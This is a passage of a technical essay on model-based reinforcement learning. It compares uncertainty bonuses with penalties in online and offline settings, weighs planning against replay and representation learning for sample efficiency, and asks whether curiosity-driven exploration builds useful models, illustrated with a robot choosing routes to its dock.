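Planners and curious agents can both estimate how unsure their model is about taking action a in state s. Call this estimate u(s, a). It may come from ensemble disagreement or from how rarely the agent has tried the action. Some agents add it to the task reward as a bonus, and others subtract it as a penalty:

r + λu (bonus) or r − λu (penalty)

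λ is the weight on the uncertainty u. Suppose λ = 1 and the robot has two routes to its dock. The model predicts a return of 1.0 for the familiar route, with u = 0, and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one, with u = 0.5. If the uncertainty is added as a bonus, the unfamiliar route scores 1.3 and the robot takes it. If it is subtracted as a penalty, the unfamiliar route scores 0.3 and the robot takes the familiar one.

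The robot would also have stayed there without any adjustment. The penalty matters when the model's prediction is too high. If the model predicted 1.2 for the unfamiliar route, a planner without the penalty would take it, but the penalty would cut the score to 0.7.

Whether it is better to reward or penalize uncertainty depends partly on how many trips are left. Suppose the familiar route is worth 1 per trip, the unfamiliar route is worth either 1.3 or 0.3 with equal probability, and one trip reveals which. The robot could try the unfamiliar route once and then keep to the better one. Over N trips it would earn 1.3N if the unfamiliar route is good and 0.3 + (N − 1) if it is bad, an average of 1.15N − 0.35.

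| Trips left | Always take the familiar route | Try the other once, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 11.15 |

The bonus therefore leads to the better choice from three trips upwards, and the penalty does for one or two.

### Optimism when the agent can find out

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave an early proof that an agent can explore efficiently. Their algorithm, E3, sorts states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least. Once it has tried every action there often enough for reliable estimates, the state becomes known.

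E3 then builds a model of the known states and one extra state, which represents all other states and has no exit. It plans in this model twice. The first plan keeps the usual rewards in the known states and sets the extra state's reward to 0, which gives the best policy for collecting reward within the known states. The second plan gives the extra state the maximum reward and the known states 0, which gives the policy most likely to leave the known states.

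Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of these plans is always useful. If the reward-collecting plan falls short of the true optimum by more than α, the missing reward must lie on paths that leave the known states. Some policy must then reach an unknown state within the planning horizon with probability greater than α divided by the largest possible return. For example, if α is 0.1 and the largest possible return is 1, that probability is more than 0.1.

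Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, merged the plans for exploring and exploiting into one. In the agent's model, every action it has not tried often enough leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent follows the best plan in this model. Because unknown actions have the highest possible value, the predicted return is at least about as high as the true optimum. If the real return matches the prediction, the policy is close to optimal; otherwise, the agent has probably tried an unknown action and recorded the result.

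A mistaken optimistic guess corrects itself because it leads the agent to test it. Each action counts as unknown for only a fixed number of tries, which limits how often such guesses can mislead the agent. But the number of tries in R-MAX's proof is enormous. With 10 states, a 10-step horizon, rewards up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, it is 64 billion for each action in each state. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a variant called V-MAX, report that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because it explores each state at random until its estimates there are reliable.

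A bonus that shrinks gradually makes better use of the first few tries. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed an algorithm called MBIE-EB, which plans with

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

where R̂ and T̂ are the estimated reward and transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states s′, and n(s, a) counts how often the agent has tried a in s. The bonus shrinks with √n because the error of an average does. At the robot's junction it is 0.14β for the left corridor, after 50 trips, and β for the right, after one.

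Strehl and Littman explain the logic with a slot-machine player who always picks the machine with the highest plausible average payout. If the range of plausible values for that machine is narrow, the choice is close to the best available, and if it is wide, the player learns something useful. In a full environment, they prove that the number of steps on which MBIE-EB acts much worse than the optimum is, with high probability, at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The bound doesn't specify when those steps will occur, since the agent may reach a new part of the environment very late.

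Agents with neural networks rarely meet the same state twice, so they replace the visit count with an estimate from the networks, such as the expected information gain in *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation*. The self-correction remains, but the guarantee is lost because the estimated bonus may be too small to cover the model's real error.

Optimism can also make an agent explore more than it needs to. *Optimistic Simulated Exploration as an Incentive for Real Exploration* (Danihelka, 2009) compares two optimistic agents in a grid of 3,277 states, where they already knew a path of 217 steps and the shortest had 203. The agent that valued every untried action at the maximum took 19,673 steps to find the shortest path and visited 3,201 states. The other agent used a model that ignored walls and assumed that an action has the same effect everywhere. By simulating short random walks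 in this model, it found the path in 2,830 steps and visited 523 states. This model was still optimistic, because ignoring walls can only make paths look shorter than they are, but it was wrong about much less. Danihelka chose its assumption to suit a grid, and he leaves open how an agent could learn such a model elsewhere.

### Pessimism when the data is fixed

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot collect more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO* that model error often drives exploration when an agent can collect new data, but can do harm when it can't. If the model wrongly favours a route, the policy trains on that prediction thousands of times and isn't tested on the real route until it is deployed. Caution can also make the agent reject a good route without ever discovering the mistake, but it then loses only the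 extra return and keeps what the records support.

MOPO trains MBPO, the Dyna-style algorithm with short branched rollouts, on a fixed dataset with the reward r − λu, where u is the model's estimated uncertainty. Its guarantee assumes that u is never smaller than the model's true error. Any policy's return in the penalized model is then a lower bound on its true return. The true return of the policy MOPO learns is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the total uncertainty the other policy accumulates in the model. The policy that collected the data should accumulate little uncertainty, so MOPO should perform about as well as that policy or better.

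This proof uses a large λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and u is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, then λ = γ/(1−γ), or 99 when γ = 0.99. A 1% error then lowers the reward by 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead choose λ by trial.

An agent penalized for uncertainty can still go beyond recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. Under the new reward, the best recorded attempt scored 1,809, while MBPO scored 2,971 without a penalty and MOPO scored 4,017 with one. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, the best recorded attempt scored 2,312, MBPO scored 14 and MOPO scored 2,531.

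*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same construction as R-MAX but penalizes uncertainty instead of rewarding it. Any state and action for which the model's accuracy is in doubt leads to a halting state, which gives a large negative reward −κ forever. An imagined rollout therefore stops at the first such step, whereas MOPO lets a policy cross an uncertain stretch if the reward beyond it is high enough. In practice, MOReL trains four networks and treats a state and action as unknown when any two networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

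MOReL's guarantee is also an approximate lower bound on real return. How much return the agent can lose depends on how soon the best policy would reach an unknown step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns span a range of 200. If the best policy first reaches an unknown step after 500 steps, the loss from missing data is at most 1.3. If it reaches one after 10 steps, the bound is 181, which is too loose to guarantee much. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case. In their tests, the hopper scored 3,642 with records from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with records of random actions.

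Comparing MOReL with a planner that had no halting state shows the effect of pessimism most directly. On three of the four simulated robots, that planner improved at first, but after a few hundred rounds it could get worse quickly as its policy exploited the model. MOReL learned steadily, and the return in its pessimistic model never rose far above the real return.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in uncertain regions, but sets the reward to 0 from then on. This discourages the agent only if continuing would have earned more than 0. In a task where each step has a negative reward, ending early could give the agent a higher return.

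In their monograph on the statistics of reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues use an upper confidence bound to reward uncertainty when agents collect their own data, and a lower one to penalize it when agents learn from a fixed dataset. For finite environments, model-based methods reach the best possible sample complexity in both settings.

### Some further data, or costly mistakes

Many agents start with recorded data and then get a limited amount of real interaction. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this setting in a bandit problem, where a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. When few rounds remain and the records cover the machines unevenly, choosing the machine with the highest lower bound on its average payout works better. When there are many more rounds than records,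 choosing by the upper bound works better. A pessimistic player may never find the best machine, because it can keep playing a worse one whose lower bound stays above the others', and it learns nothing about the machines it doesn't play.

Their algorithm, OTO, switches between optimism and caution by keeping an exploration budget. It sets a safe benchmark slightly below what the records guarantee. Cautious rounds, including future ones, add a little to the budget, and exploratory rounds that might earn less than the benchmark reduce it. OTO plays optimistically while the budget is positive and cautiously otherwise, so a player with many rounds ahead can explore early. Sentenac and colleagues prove that OTO does nearly as well as the better of the two strategies at any point. However, a slot machine has no states, so a bad choice never puts the player in a worse one.

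*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues against rewarding uncertainty, penalizing it, or gradually switching from one to the other. Optimistic agents can misuse their records and suddenly get worse when they start to act, while pessimistic ones improve slowly. The paper instead proposes *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one possibility from its beliefs and acts as though it were true. The robot with two routes would try the unfamiliar one half the time, and stop once it learned that the route was bad.

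Damage changes the calculation for the two routes. If the bad route also caused damage worth 10, a trial would be worthwhile only with at least 36 trips. If it wrecked the robot and ended all further trips, the trial would earn 0.65N + 0.15 on average, which is less than N for any number of trips. The argument that optimism corrects itself assumes that the agent survives its mistakes. This is a reason to use penalties on physical machines even when more data is available. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a penalty for real robots, adapting MOPO's to a different policy-learning algorithm.

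An agent can also reward uncertainty at one stage and penalize it at another. When E3 plans to collect reward, it gives everything unknown a reward of 0, the lowest possible, so apart from estimation error the plan never overestimates what the policy will earn. Plan2Explore seeks disagreement among its five networks while it explores but ignores it when it learns a task. The disagreement could serve as a penalty at that point, when errors in the model no longer lead to useful data. *MOORe* (2022) works in the other order, starting from a policy trained with MOPO's penalty and then learning online.

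### When the estimate itself is wrong

All of this assumes that u is roughly right. An uncertainty estimate is *calibrated* if it matches the actual errors. For example, real outcomes should fall inside the model's 90% ranges about 90% of the time.

MOPO's u is a heuristic. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and they say that it has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in such methods as typically ensemble disagreement, but a predicted standard deviation mainly measures how random the outcome is predicted to be. At the junction, the sticking door gives the left corridor a standard deviation of 0.49, while a network that has fitted the single trip to the right may predict almost no scatter there. The penalty would then fall on the left corridor, even though its odds are well estimated.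 *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that later researchers tried several alternative heuristics within MOPO.

Penalizing uncertainty has also given uneven results. On a standard set of 12 offline tests, where 100 is expert level, Yu and colleagues' penalty method, MOPO, beat plain MBPO in 11. The exception was a hopping robot task in which half the records came from a fully trained policy. There MOPO scored 24, MBPO 56, and a program that copied the recorded actions 112. MOReL scored 109 on the same records, though it differs from MOPO in more than its uncertainty estimate. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to match expert behaviour in its records, although calibrated uncertainty and a well-chosen penalty weight λ should give only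 safe improvements. Poor calibration is a likely cause, but a poorly chosen λ could have the same effect.

An uncertainty estimate that is too low harms both kinds of agent. Suppose the networks agree about the unfamiliar route, so u is 0.1 when it should be 0.5. The bonus raises the route's score from 0.8 to only 0.9, so the optimistic robot never tries it or finds the mistake. If the model instead predicts 1.2 for the route, the pessimistic robot scores it at 1.1 and takes it, though a correct penalty would have stopped it. An estimate that is too high makes an optimistic agent waste steps, but its visits usually lower the estimate. Changing λ can fix an estimate that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, but not one that is accurate in familiar states and too low elsewhere.

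Before choosing whether to reward or penalize uncertainty, designers can test whether the estimate u is high where the model's errors are large. Randomly held-out transitions resemble the training data, so they test only the easy case. A harder test is to leave out a whole region, such as every trip down one corridor, train the model on the rest, and compare u with the model's errors in the omitted region. Once the agent can act, its real returns should on average be no lower than its penalized predictions. If they are lower, the penalty is too small and it is too early to switch to a bonus. If they are well above the predictions and many trips remain, the designer has a case for reducing the penalty and then turning it into a bonus.

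Information about how much harm the worst mistake could do has to come from outside the model. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues point out that a latent state can hold enough information to predict reward and still omit a fact that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. For example, if the members of an ensemble share a latent state that omits a staircase, their predictions near it could match closely even though none of them represents it.

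## How much real interaction each use saves

Planning with a learned model saves real interaction by getting more learning out of each recorded transition, while a curiosity reward saves it by leading the agent to transitions that undirected exploration would rarely produce.

Suppose the robot has to reach its dock 50 times before it knows the route reliably, but only 5 times if it can also practise in its model. Random wandering reaches a distant dock once in 1,000 attempts, and curious exploration once in 20. The number of attempts is roughly the number of successes needed divided by the chance of success:

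| Agent | Attempts, distant dock | Attempts, nearby dock (found every second time) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 50,000 | 100 |
| Planning | 5,000 | 10 |
| Curiosity | 1,000 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 10 |

At the distant dock, planning cuts the real interaction needed by a factor of 10 and curiosity by a factor of 50, for a combined factor of 500. At the nearby dock, curiosity saves nothing because the robot gets there anyway. The measured benefit of curiosity therefore depends heavily on how hard the rewards are to find. A real robot's chances improve as it learns, so the true numbers would be lower.

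### Bounds for small problems

When there are only S states and A actions, theorists can put figures on both savings. Let ε be the largest shortfall in return that the designers will accept. Suppose the agent can sample any action in any state at will, so it has no need to explore. Counting transitions and planning in the resulting table then takes on the order of

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, and in the worst case no method can manage with fewer. Standard Q-learning, which applies Dyna's update rule to real transitions only, takes on the order of SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²). The difference is one factor of the effective horizon, or 100 when γ = 0.99. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody yet knows whether a model-free method can reach the optimum for every problem size and still use less memory than a model does.

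Although the table has S²A entries, so few samples are enough because the planner doesn't need every entry to be right. For each state and action, it needs only the average value of the next state, which is a single number.

That shortcut fails if nobody has specified the reward yet. Suppose an action can lead to any of 100 rooms. After n tries, the error in one average shrinks like 1/√n, but the total error over 100 probabilities shrinks like √(100/n), so the same accuracy takes 100 times as many tries. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proves that an agent that must be ready for any reward can't avoid this extra factor of S, the number of states.

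Their algorithm uses both an artificial reward and a planner:

1. For each state and each step of an episode, it sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. An existing learning algorithm then finds policies that get there.
2. It runs these policies in random order and records the transitions.
3. It estimates the dynamics by counting.
4. When somebody supplies a reward, it plans in the table without collecting more data.

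The algorithm ignores states that every policy reaches with probability less than δ = ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode. There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and reaching an ignored one loses at most H in reward, so ignoring them all lowers the expected total reward by at most SH × δ × H = ε/2.

The table gives the number of episodes needed, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors, when the dynamics can change between steps of an episode.

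| What the data must support | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One known reward | SAH³/ε² |
| N rewards fixed in advance | About the same, times log N |
| Any reward | S²AH³/ε² |

For the last row, Jin and colleagues proved an upper bound with H⁵ and a lower bound with H². Later work reduced the upper bound to H³, according to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024). The middle row is based on *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which showed that preparing for a moderate number of fixed rewards takes hardly more data than preparing for one.

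An agent that started afresh for each of N tasks would need N times the interaction in the first row, so exploring once for any reward saves interaction after about S tasks. If the tasks are listed beforehand, it saves interaction almost at once, because the full factor of S comes from not knowing which tasks the designers will set.

These bounds are less practical than they look. The original one also contains a term of S⁴AH⁷/ε. With 100 states and 20 steps per episode, this is the larger of the two terms until ε falls below about 0.00000025, so nobody would ever collect data in the range where only the factor of S matters.

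### Simulated robots

MBPO provided the best-known early measurement of how much real interaction planning saves. Janner and colleagues found that on a simulated four-legged "ant", MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, its model-free counterpart, did after three million.

MBPO uses fewer real steps than soft actor-critic but more computation. Soft actor-critic updates its policy about once per real step, for a total of three million updates. MBPO makes 20 to 40 updates per real step, for a total of 6 to 12 million. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports a 2.5- to 5-fold increase in updates, and says that the large number of simulated rollouts MBPO also needs slows training significantly.

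MBPO's advantage, reported in 2019, was over the model-free agents of that year. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares four more recent agents on four sets of tasks. Two of them, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, plan with a learned model. The other two, NASDAQ and MR.Q, learn to predict what happens next but use the prediction only to train the network's internal representation, which a model-free learner then uses.

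| Agent | Gym robots | Control tasks, physical state | Control tasks, camera images | Atari, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 1.50 | 898 | 701 | 0.42 |
| MR.Q | 1.36 | 886 | 686 | 0.41 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.20 | 868 | 501 | – |
| DreamerV3 | 0.68 | 577 | 452 | 0.54 |
| NASDAQ without prediction | 1.30 | 834 | 375 | 0.23 |

The scores are *interquartile means*, which average the middle half of the results so that a few extreme ones don't dominate. In the Gym column, 1 is the score of TD3, a model-free algorithm. The control tasks have a maximum score of 1,000. On Atari, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of average human play.

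By 2026, the agents that plan no longer led on robots. TD-MPC2 is close behind when it receives the physical state, but its score on the Gym robots is so far out of line with its other results that the settings probably matter as much as the method. The last row is the most informative because it changes only one thing. Removing prediction from NASDAQ lowers the score slightly when the input is a physical state and by nearly half when the input is an image.

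### Two hours of Atari

The last column of that table shows results on the usual test of sample efficiency, which gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. That is about two hours of play per game, since every action lasts four frames. DreamerV3 is ahead of the other agents in the table, though it has about 200 million parameters, 40 times as many as NASDAQ.

The best model-free agents score higher still. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports 0.84 for Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF) and 0.96 for MeanQ-BBF, which averages the value estimates of five copies of BBF. BBF uses a large network, updates it often from stored experience, and regularly resets some of its layers. Both scores may understate what the method can achieve, because the researchers updated the networks a quarter as often as BBF's developers recommend.

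The comparison with DreamerV3 uses scores from two papers. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not run a planning agent, though they say that EfficientZero V2, a planning agent descended from MuZero, achieves strong results. So model-free agents were competitive at this budget in late 2026, but these scores don't prove that they were the best.

BBF is model-free only in the sense that it never uses a dynamics model's predictions to choose actions or generate experience. It does learn such a model, because it trains its network to predict its own latent representation of future states.

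### Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft

The 26 games in the two-hour test don't require advanced exploration, so the test provides almost no evidence about curiosity. Evidence for curiosity comes from games like Montezuma's Revenge, with agents trained on far more play. In the 2018 experiments that introduced random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues trained agents for about two billion frames, over a year of continuous play. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged about 2,500 points without a bonus and about 8,200 with RND, compared with about 4,750 for an average human.

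An agent given a bonus for its dynamics model's prediction error scored 400 points, less than an agent with no bonus. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through a doorway. Like the agents with the television, it kept earning the bonus from an outcome it couldn't predict, so it went back and forth between two rooms.

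Later methods are quicker, but an agent trained with Hou and colleagues' learning-progress reward still needed 20 million steps to score its first points, 200 times as many as the two-hour test allows. Curiosity can make a sparse-reward game learnable, but in every experiment here it still took a lot of real interaction.

DreamerV3's best-known result is finding diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings. In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, every run did so within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 actions a second. The model-free agents it was compared with got no further than an iron pickaxe. This is good evidence for planning on a long task, but the researchers also gave a reward at each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, which reduced the need for curiosity-driven exploration.

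### Replay as a rival to the model

Most model-free agents keep recorded transitions in a *replay buffer* and learn from them repeatedly. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) argues that this buffer can do much of what a learned model does. If a model had learned every recorded transition perfectly, and the agent used it only to generate transitions from states it had visited, the generated transitions would be the same as the recorded ones, so the agent could have read them from memory. A real model makes mistakes, which should make it worse than memory for this purpose.

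They also showed that a model can make learning unstable in a way that replay can't. Take two states that never give any reward, and let the agent estimate their values as w and 2w, with γ = 0.99. The right answer is w = 0, but suppose it starts at 1:

- After a step from the first state to the second, the estimate for the first is 1 and its target is 0.99 × 2, or 1.98. The update raises w.
- After a step from the second state, the estimate is 2 and the target is at most 1.98. The update lowers w.

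In a recorded episode, the agent must leave the second state as often as it enters it, so there are enough downward updates to bring w to zero. If a model generates many steps into the second state and few out of it, w can grow without limit. This can happen even with a perfectly accurate model, because the cause is the agent's choice of starting states.

"When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?" (2019) compares SimPLe with a version of Rainbow, an existing replay agent, modified to learn more often from each step. SimPLe, from the same year, learned to predict Atari screens and trained its policy only inside that model. Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70,000 real steps per game, while SimPLe had used about 100,000. At 100,000 steps, Rainbow was about 25% ahead. SimPLe had trained on 15.2 million simulated transitions and Rainbow on 3.2 million replayed ones.

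van Hasselt and colleagues expected a model to help when an agent uses it to look ahead from its current state, as MuZero and TD-MPC2 do, because the replay buffer rarely contains that exact state. If the model predicts a false shortcut, the agent tries it and records what really happens, so the error does less harm. In a small grid world, searching further ahead reduced the number of steps the agent needed. They also found that using a model backwards, to update the states that might have led to a recorded one, made early learning faster than using it forwards.

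### What a perfect model added

If model error is what limits planning, a perfect model should help a great deal. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* by replacing the learned model with the simulator.

*Value expansion* uses a model to improve the target from which the critic learns. After a real step with reward r₀, the model supplies H more rewards, and the critic's own estimate V covers the rest:

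r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴr_H + γᴴ⁺¹V(s_H₊₁)

With H = 0, this is the ordinary model-free target. A larger H should make the target more accurate because it depends less on the critic's estimate. A related method uses the same expansion to update the actor, passing gradients back through the simulated steps, and Dreamer uses the expansion for both the critic's target and the actor's update.

One study tested horizons from 0 to 30 steps on five simulated control tasks, with nine seeds each. Even with a perfect model, critic expansion raised final performance by at most about 20% over plain soft actor-critic, and horizons beyond 5 steps added almost nothing. With a learned model, there was no significant gain. Actor expansion got worse at long horizons with either model. On the half-cheetah task, its gradients exploded after as few as three steps with the perfect model.

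The targets became more variable as the horizon H grew, but removing the policy's randomness or averaging each target over 30 rollouts made no difference. Changing the discount factor also made no difference. The average target was about the same at every horizon, which suggests that the critic was already right on average and the model had little to correct.

*Retrace*, a model-free method, learned about as fast per real step as critic expansion with a learned model, and ran up to 15 times faster. It computes similar multi-step targets from recorded experience, giving less weight to recorded actions that the current policy would be unlikely to take.

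This result does not settle how useful planning is in general. Palenicek and colleagues deliberately left out Dyna-style methods, because an agent that trains on transitions from a perfect model has, in effect, unlimited real data. They also did not test search at decision time. Their control tasks give reward often, which makes it easy for a critic to learn accurate values. Looking further ahead could matter more when the reward is many steps away and the critic has not yet learned about it.

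### Prediction without planning

In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) suspected that the main benefit of a world model is the representation a network learns from it, rather than planning. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to predict its next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends. It then passes the latent state to a model-free actor and critic and never generates a rollout. In tests on 118 environments, it was competitive with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which need more compute to run.

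*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to agents that learn many tasks at once. It compared MR.Q with Newt, a recent world-model agent built for hundreds of tasks. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks with 10 million steps, and kept its lead in longer runs of up to 50 million. It also adapted faster to tasks it had not trained on, which matters because reuse on new tasks is one of the oldest arguments for learning a model.

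Another, cleaner experiment on two simulated robots added only the prediction losses to PPO, a standard model-free algorithm. The version with prediction did better at each of four network sizes, and plain PPO gained little or nothing from a larger network.

The comparison with Newt is less convincing. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also ran TD3 without prediction or a learned representation, giving it only the raw state and an encoded description of the task. It matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where they tried it. Newt was therefore probably a weak baseline at these budgets, perhaps because its developers evaluate it at 100 million steps. If so, beating it doesn't show that the winning agent's strength came from its representation.

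### The modellers' replies

One reply is that the comparison may come out differently with images and longer training. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares agents on Atari after 2.5 million steps per game. Its own model-free agent, which shapes its representation by predicting latent dynamics, had a mean score of 2.54 times the human level, compared with 3.74 for DreamerV3 and 1.08 for Rainbow. Since the paper's own agent scored lower than DreamerV3, there is little reason to suspect that the comparison favours Dreamer. However, a few games with very high scores can raise the mean substantially, and the camera-image results in the earlier table support the opposite conclusion.

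Other agents can also match or beat DreamerV3 at larger frame budgets. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trained Wayfarer, an agent that discovers its own multi-step actions, for 200 million frames on a set of difficult games. Averaged over all of training, Wayfarer did as well as or better than DreamerV3 on every summary measure.

The replay argument applies only to actions the agent actually took. MBPO starts from recorded states but simulates the actions its current policy would choose there, and the replay buffer does not contain their outcomes. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* gives two reasons why this saves real steps. The new transitions avoid the instability caused by too many updates on the same data, and they reflect the current policy, whereas the buffer mostly holds transitions from older policies.

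This seems right about MBPO, since the same number of updates without simulated data did not match its performance. But the argument has weakened since 2019. BBF is a model-free agent whose periodic resets were designed to let it make many updates per step without harm, and they work well enough for it to beat DreamerV3's published score.

PETS can also reuse its model when the reward changes, simply by replanning. MR.Q's critic learns the value of one policy for one reward or a fixed list of tasks, so a new reward requires new experience or at least another round of learning from its buffer. The faster adaptation that Obando-Ceron and colleagues found is evidence against this advantage of planning, but it concerns further training on a new task and doesn't let an agent act on a new reward immediately.

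### What the savings cost in computation

Several of these results exchange one resource for another:

| Comparison | Real interaction | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| MBPO and soft actor-critic | A tenth of the steps on the ant | 2.5 to 5 times the updates, plus rollouts |
| SimPLe and tuned Rainbow | Slightly more steps for the same score | 15.2 million simulated transitions, against 3.2 million replayed |
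| Critic expansion and Retrace | About the same | Up to 15 times the running time |
| MeanQ-BBF and BBF | The same steps, for 0.96 against 0.84 | 8.1 times the processor hours |

The last row involves no planning. An agent can use extra computation to raise its score without using a model for rollouts, so if a planner wins with ten times the computing time, its model may not be the reason. Extra computation doesn't always help, though. When Feigenbaum and colleagues widened BBF's network to about the size of all five copies together, it took 14 times the processor hours and scored 0.72, lower than before.

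Curiosity is cheaper per step, since most intrinsic rewards, VIME's excepted, need only one or a few extra passes through a network.

Whether saving real steps justifies the extra computation depends on how long each step takes. At 20 steps a second, three million steps on a physical robot take almost 42 hours, and 300,000 take a little over four. That saving easily justifies a few extra days on a processor. In a simulator that runs 5,000 steps a second, the same three million take ten minutes, and tripling the training computation to save nine of them would make little sense. Most of the evidence about sample efficiency comes from simulators, where few people need to save steps.

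### Physical robots

DayDreamer, a 2022 project by Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, ran a Dreamer agent directly on robots. A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator or manual resets. With the same small amount of interaction, soft actor-critic learned to roll over but not to stand or walk. When the researchers began pushing the Dreamer robot, it adapted within ten minutes. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a planner and a model-free agent on physical robots, where sample efficiency matters. Soft actor-critic dates from 2018, though, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model-free agent like MR.Q.

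Hoffman, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning More With Less*, trained a policy for Spot, a commercial four-legged robot with an arm. Spot's built-in controller is secret, so outsiders cannot write down exactly how it responds to commands. The researchers steered the robot by hand, recorded 15 transitions a second and fitted a dynamics model to between 1,000 and 5,000 of them. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic entirely inside the model, then ran it on the robot, whose gripper had to follow an ellipse and a helix in the air.

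At 15 transitions per second, 1,000 transitions amount to 67 seconds of data. The researchers sampled them at random from a longer recording, so the robot moved for longer than that, but 67 seconds is still very little data for this field.

Much of the saving came from building prior knowledge of the physics into the model. It starts from simple equations of motion for the base and the arm, with plausible ranges for the unknown constants, and learns the rest from data. With 2,000 transitions on the ellipse, a network without this prior knowledge had an error 147% higher than the combined model's, and the equations alone, fitted to the same data, had an error 153% higher. Even with 5,000 transitions, the network did worse than the combined model did with 1,000.

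The experiment by Hoffman and colleagues shows that planning in a learned model can work on a real robot with a few minutes of data, if the model doesn't have to learn elementary mechanics from scratch. It doesn't show how many steps a model-free agent would have needed, because it compared only different models. It also doesn't test exploration, because a person chose where the robot went.

### An experiment that would settle it

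The agents in most of these comparisons differ in far more than how they use a model. DreamerV3 and MR.Q have different network sizes, losses, update schedules and learning algorithms, and any of these could explain a difference of 0.13 on Atari. A decisive experiment would take one agent and change only what it does with its dynamics model:

- The model only shapes the representation, as in MR.Q.
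- The model also generates transitions for the policy to learn from.
- The model also searches for an action at decision time.
- An ensemble of models supplies a disagreement reward, but the policy learns only from real steps.
- The agent plans towards disagreement, as Plan2Explore does.

All five versions would get the same network size, processor hours and tuning effort. The researchers would run each version once on the same set of recorded transitions, to measure how well it uses a given amount of data, and once on data it collects itself, which also measures exploration. The tasks would have to include some with frequent reward and some where random behaviour almost never finds any.

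NASDAQ's ablation turns prediction on and off, Palenicek and colleagues swapped a learned model for a perfect one, and Sekar and colleagues compared planned disagreement with retrospective disagreement. None of these studies compared representation-only and planning versions of the same agent at equal computing time. If the planning version needed clearly fewer real steps in that comparison, representation alone could not explain the savings. If both needed about the same number, a designer with a single task would have little reason to spend computing time on rollouts, and the argument for planning would rest on new rewards and on robots that must learn from minutes of data.

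## Whether curiosity builds the model a planner needs

Agents like Plan2Explore first learn a model through curiosity-driven exploration, then plan with that model when given a task. This works only if curiosity makes the model accurate where the planner needs it to be.

Suppose the robot's store room contains forty boxes, and each slides differently. A curious robot pushes them all until it can predict how they move, because its model can still improve there. A planner that has to reach the dock doesn't need to know anything about the boxes. Its estimates for the two corridors can also be rough, as long as they rank the corridors correctly. The hours spent on the boxes are useful only if the designers later ask the robot to fetch one.

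### Accurate models that plan badly

Researchers usually train a model to predict the next state, then give it to a planner that maximises reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the gap between these two aims *objective mismatch*. They used PETS to train 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah. For each model, they compared its *log-likelihood*, the average logarithm of the probability it gave to recorded next states, with the reward a planner earned using it.

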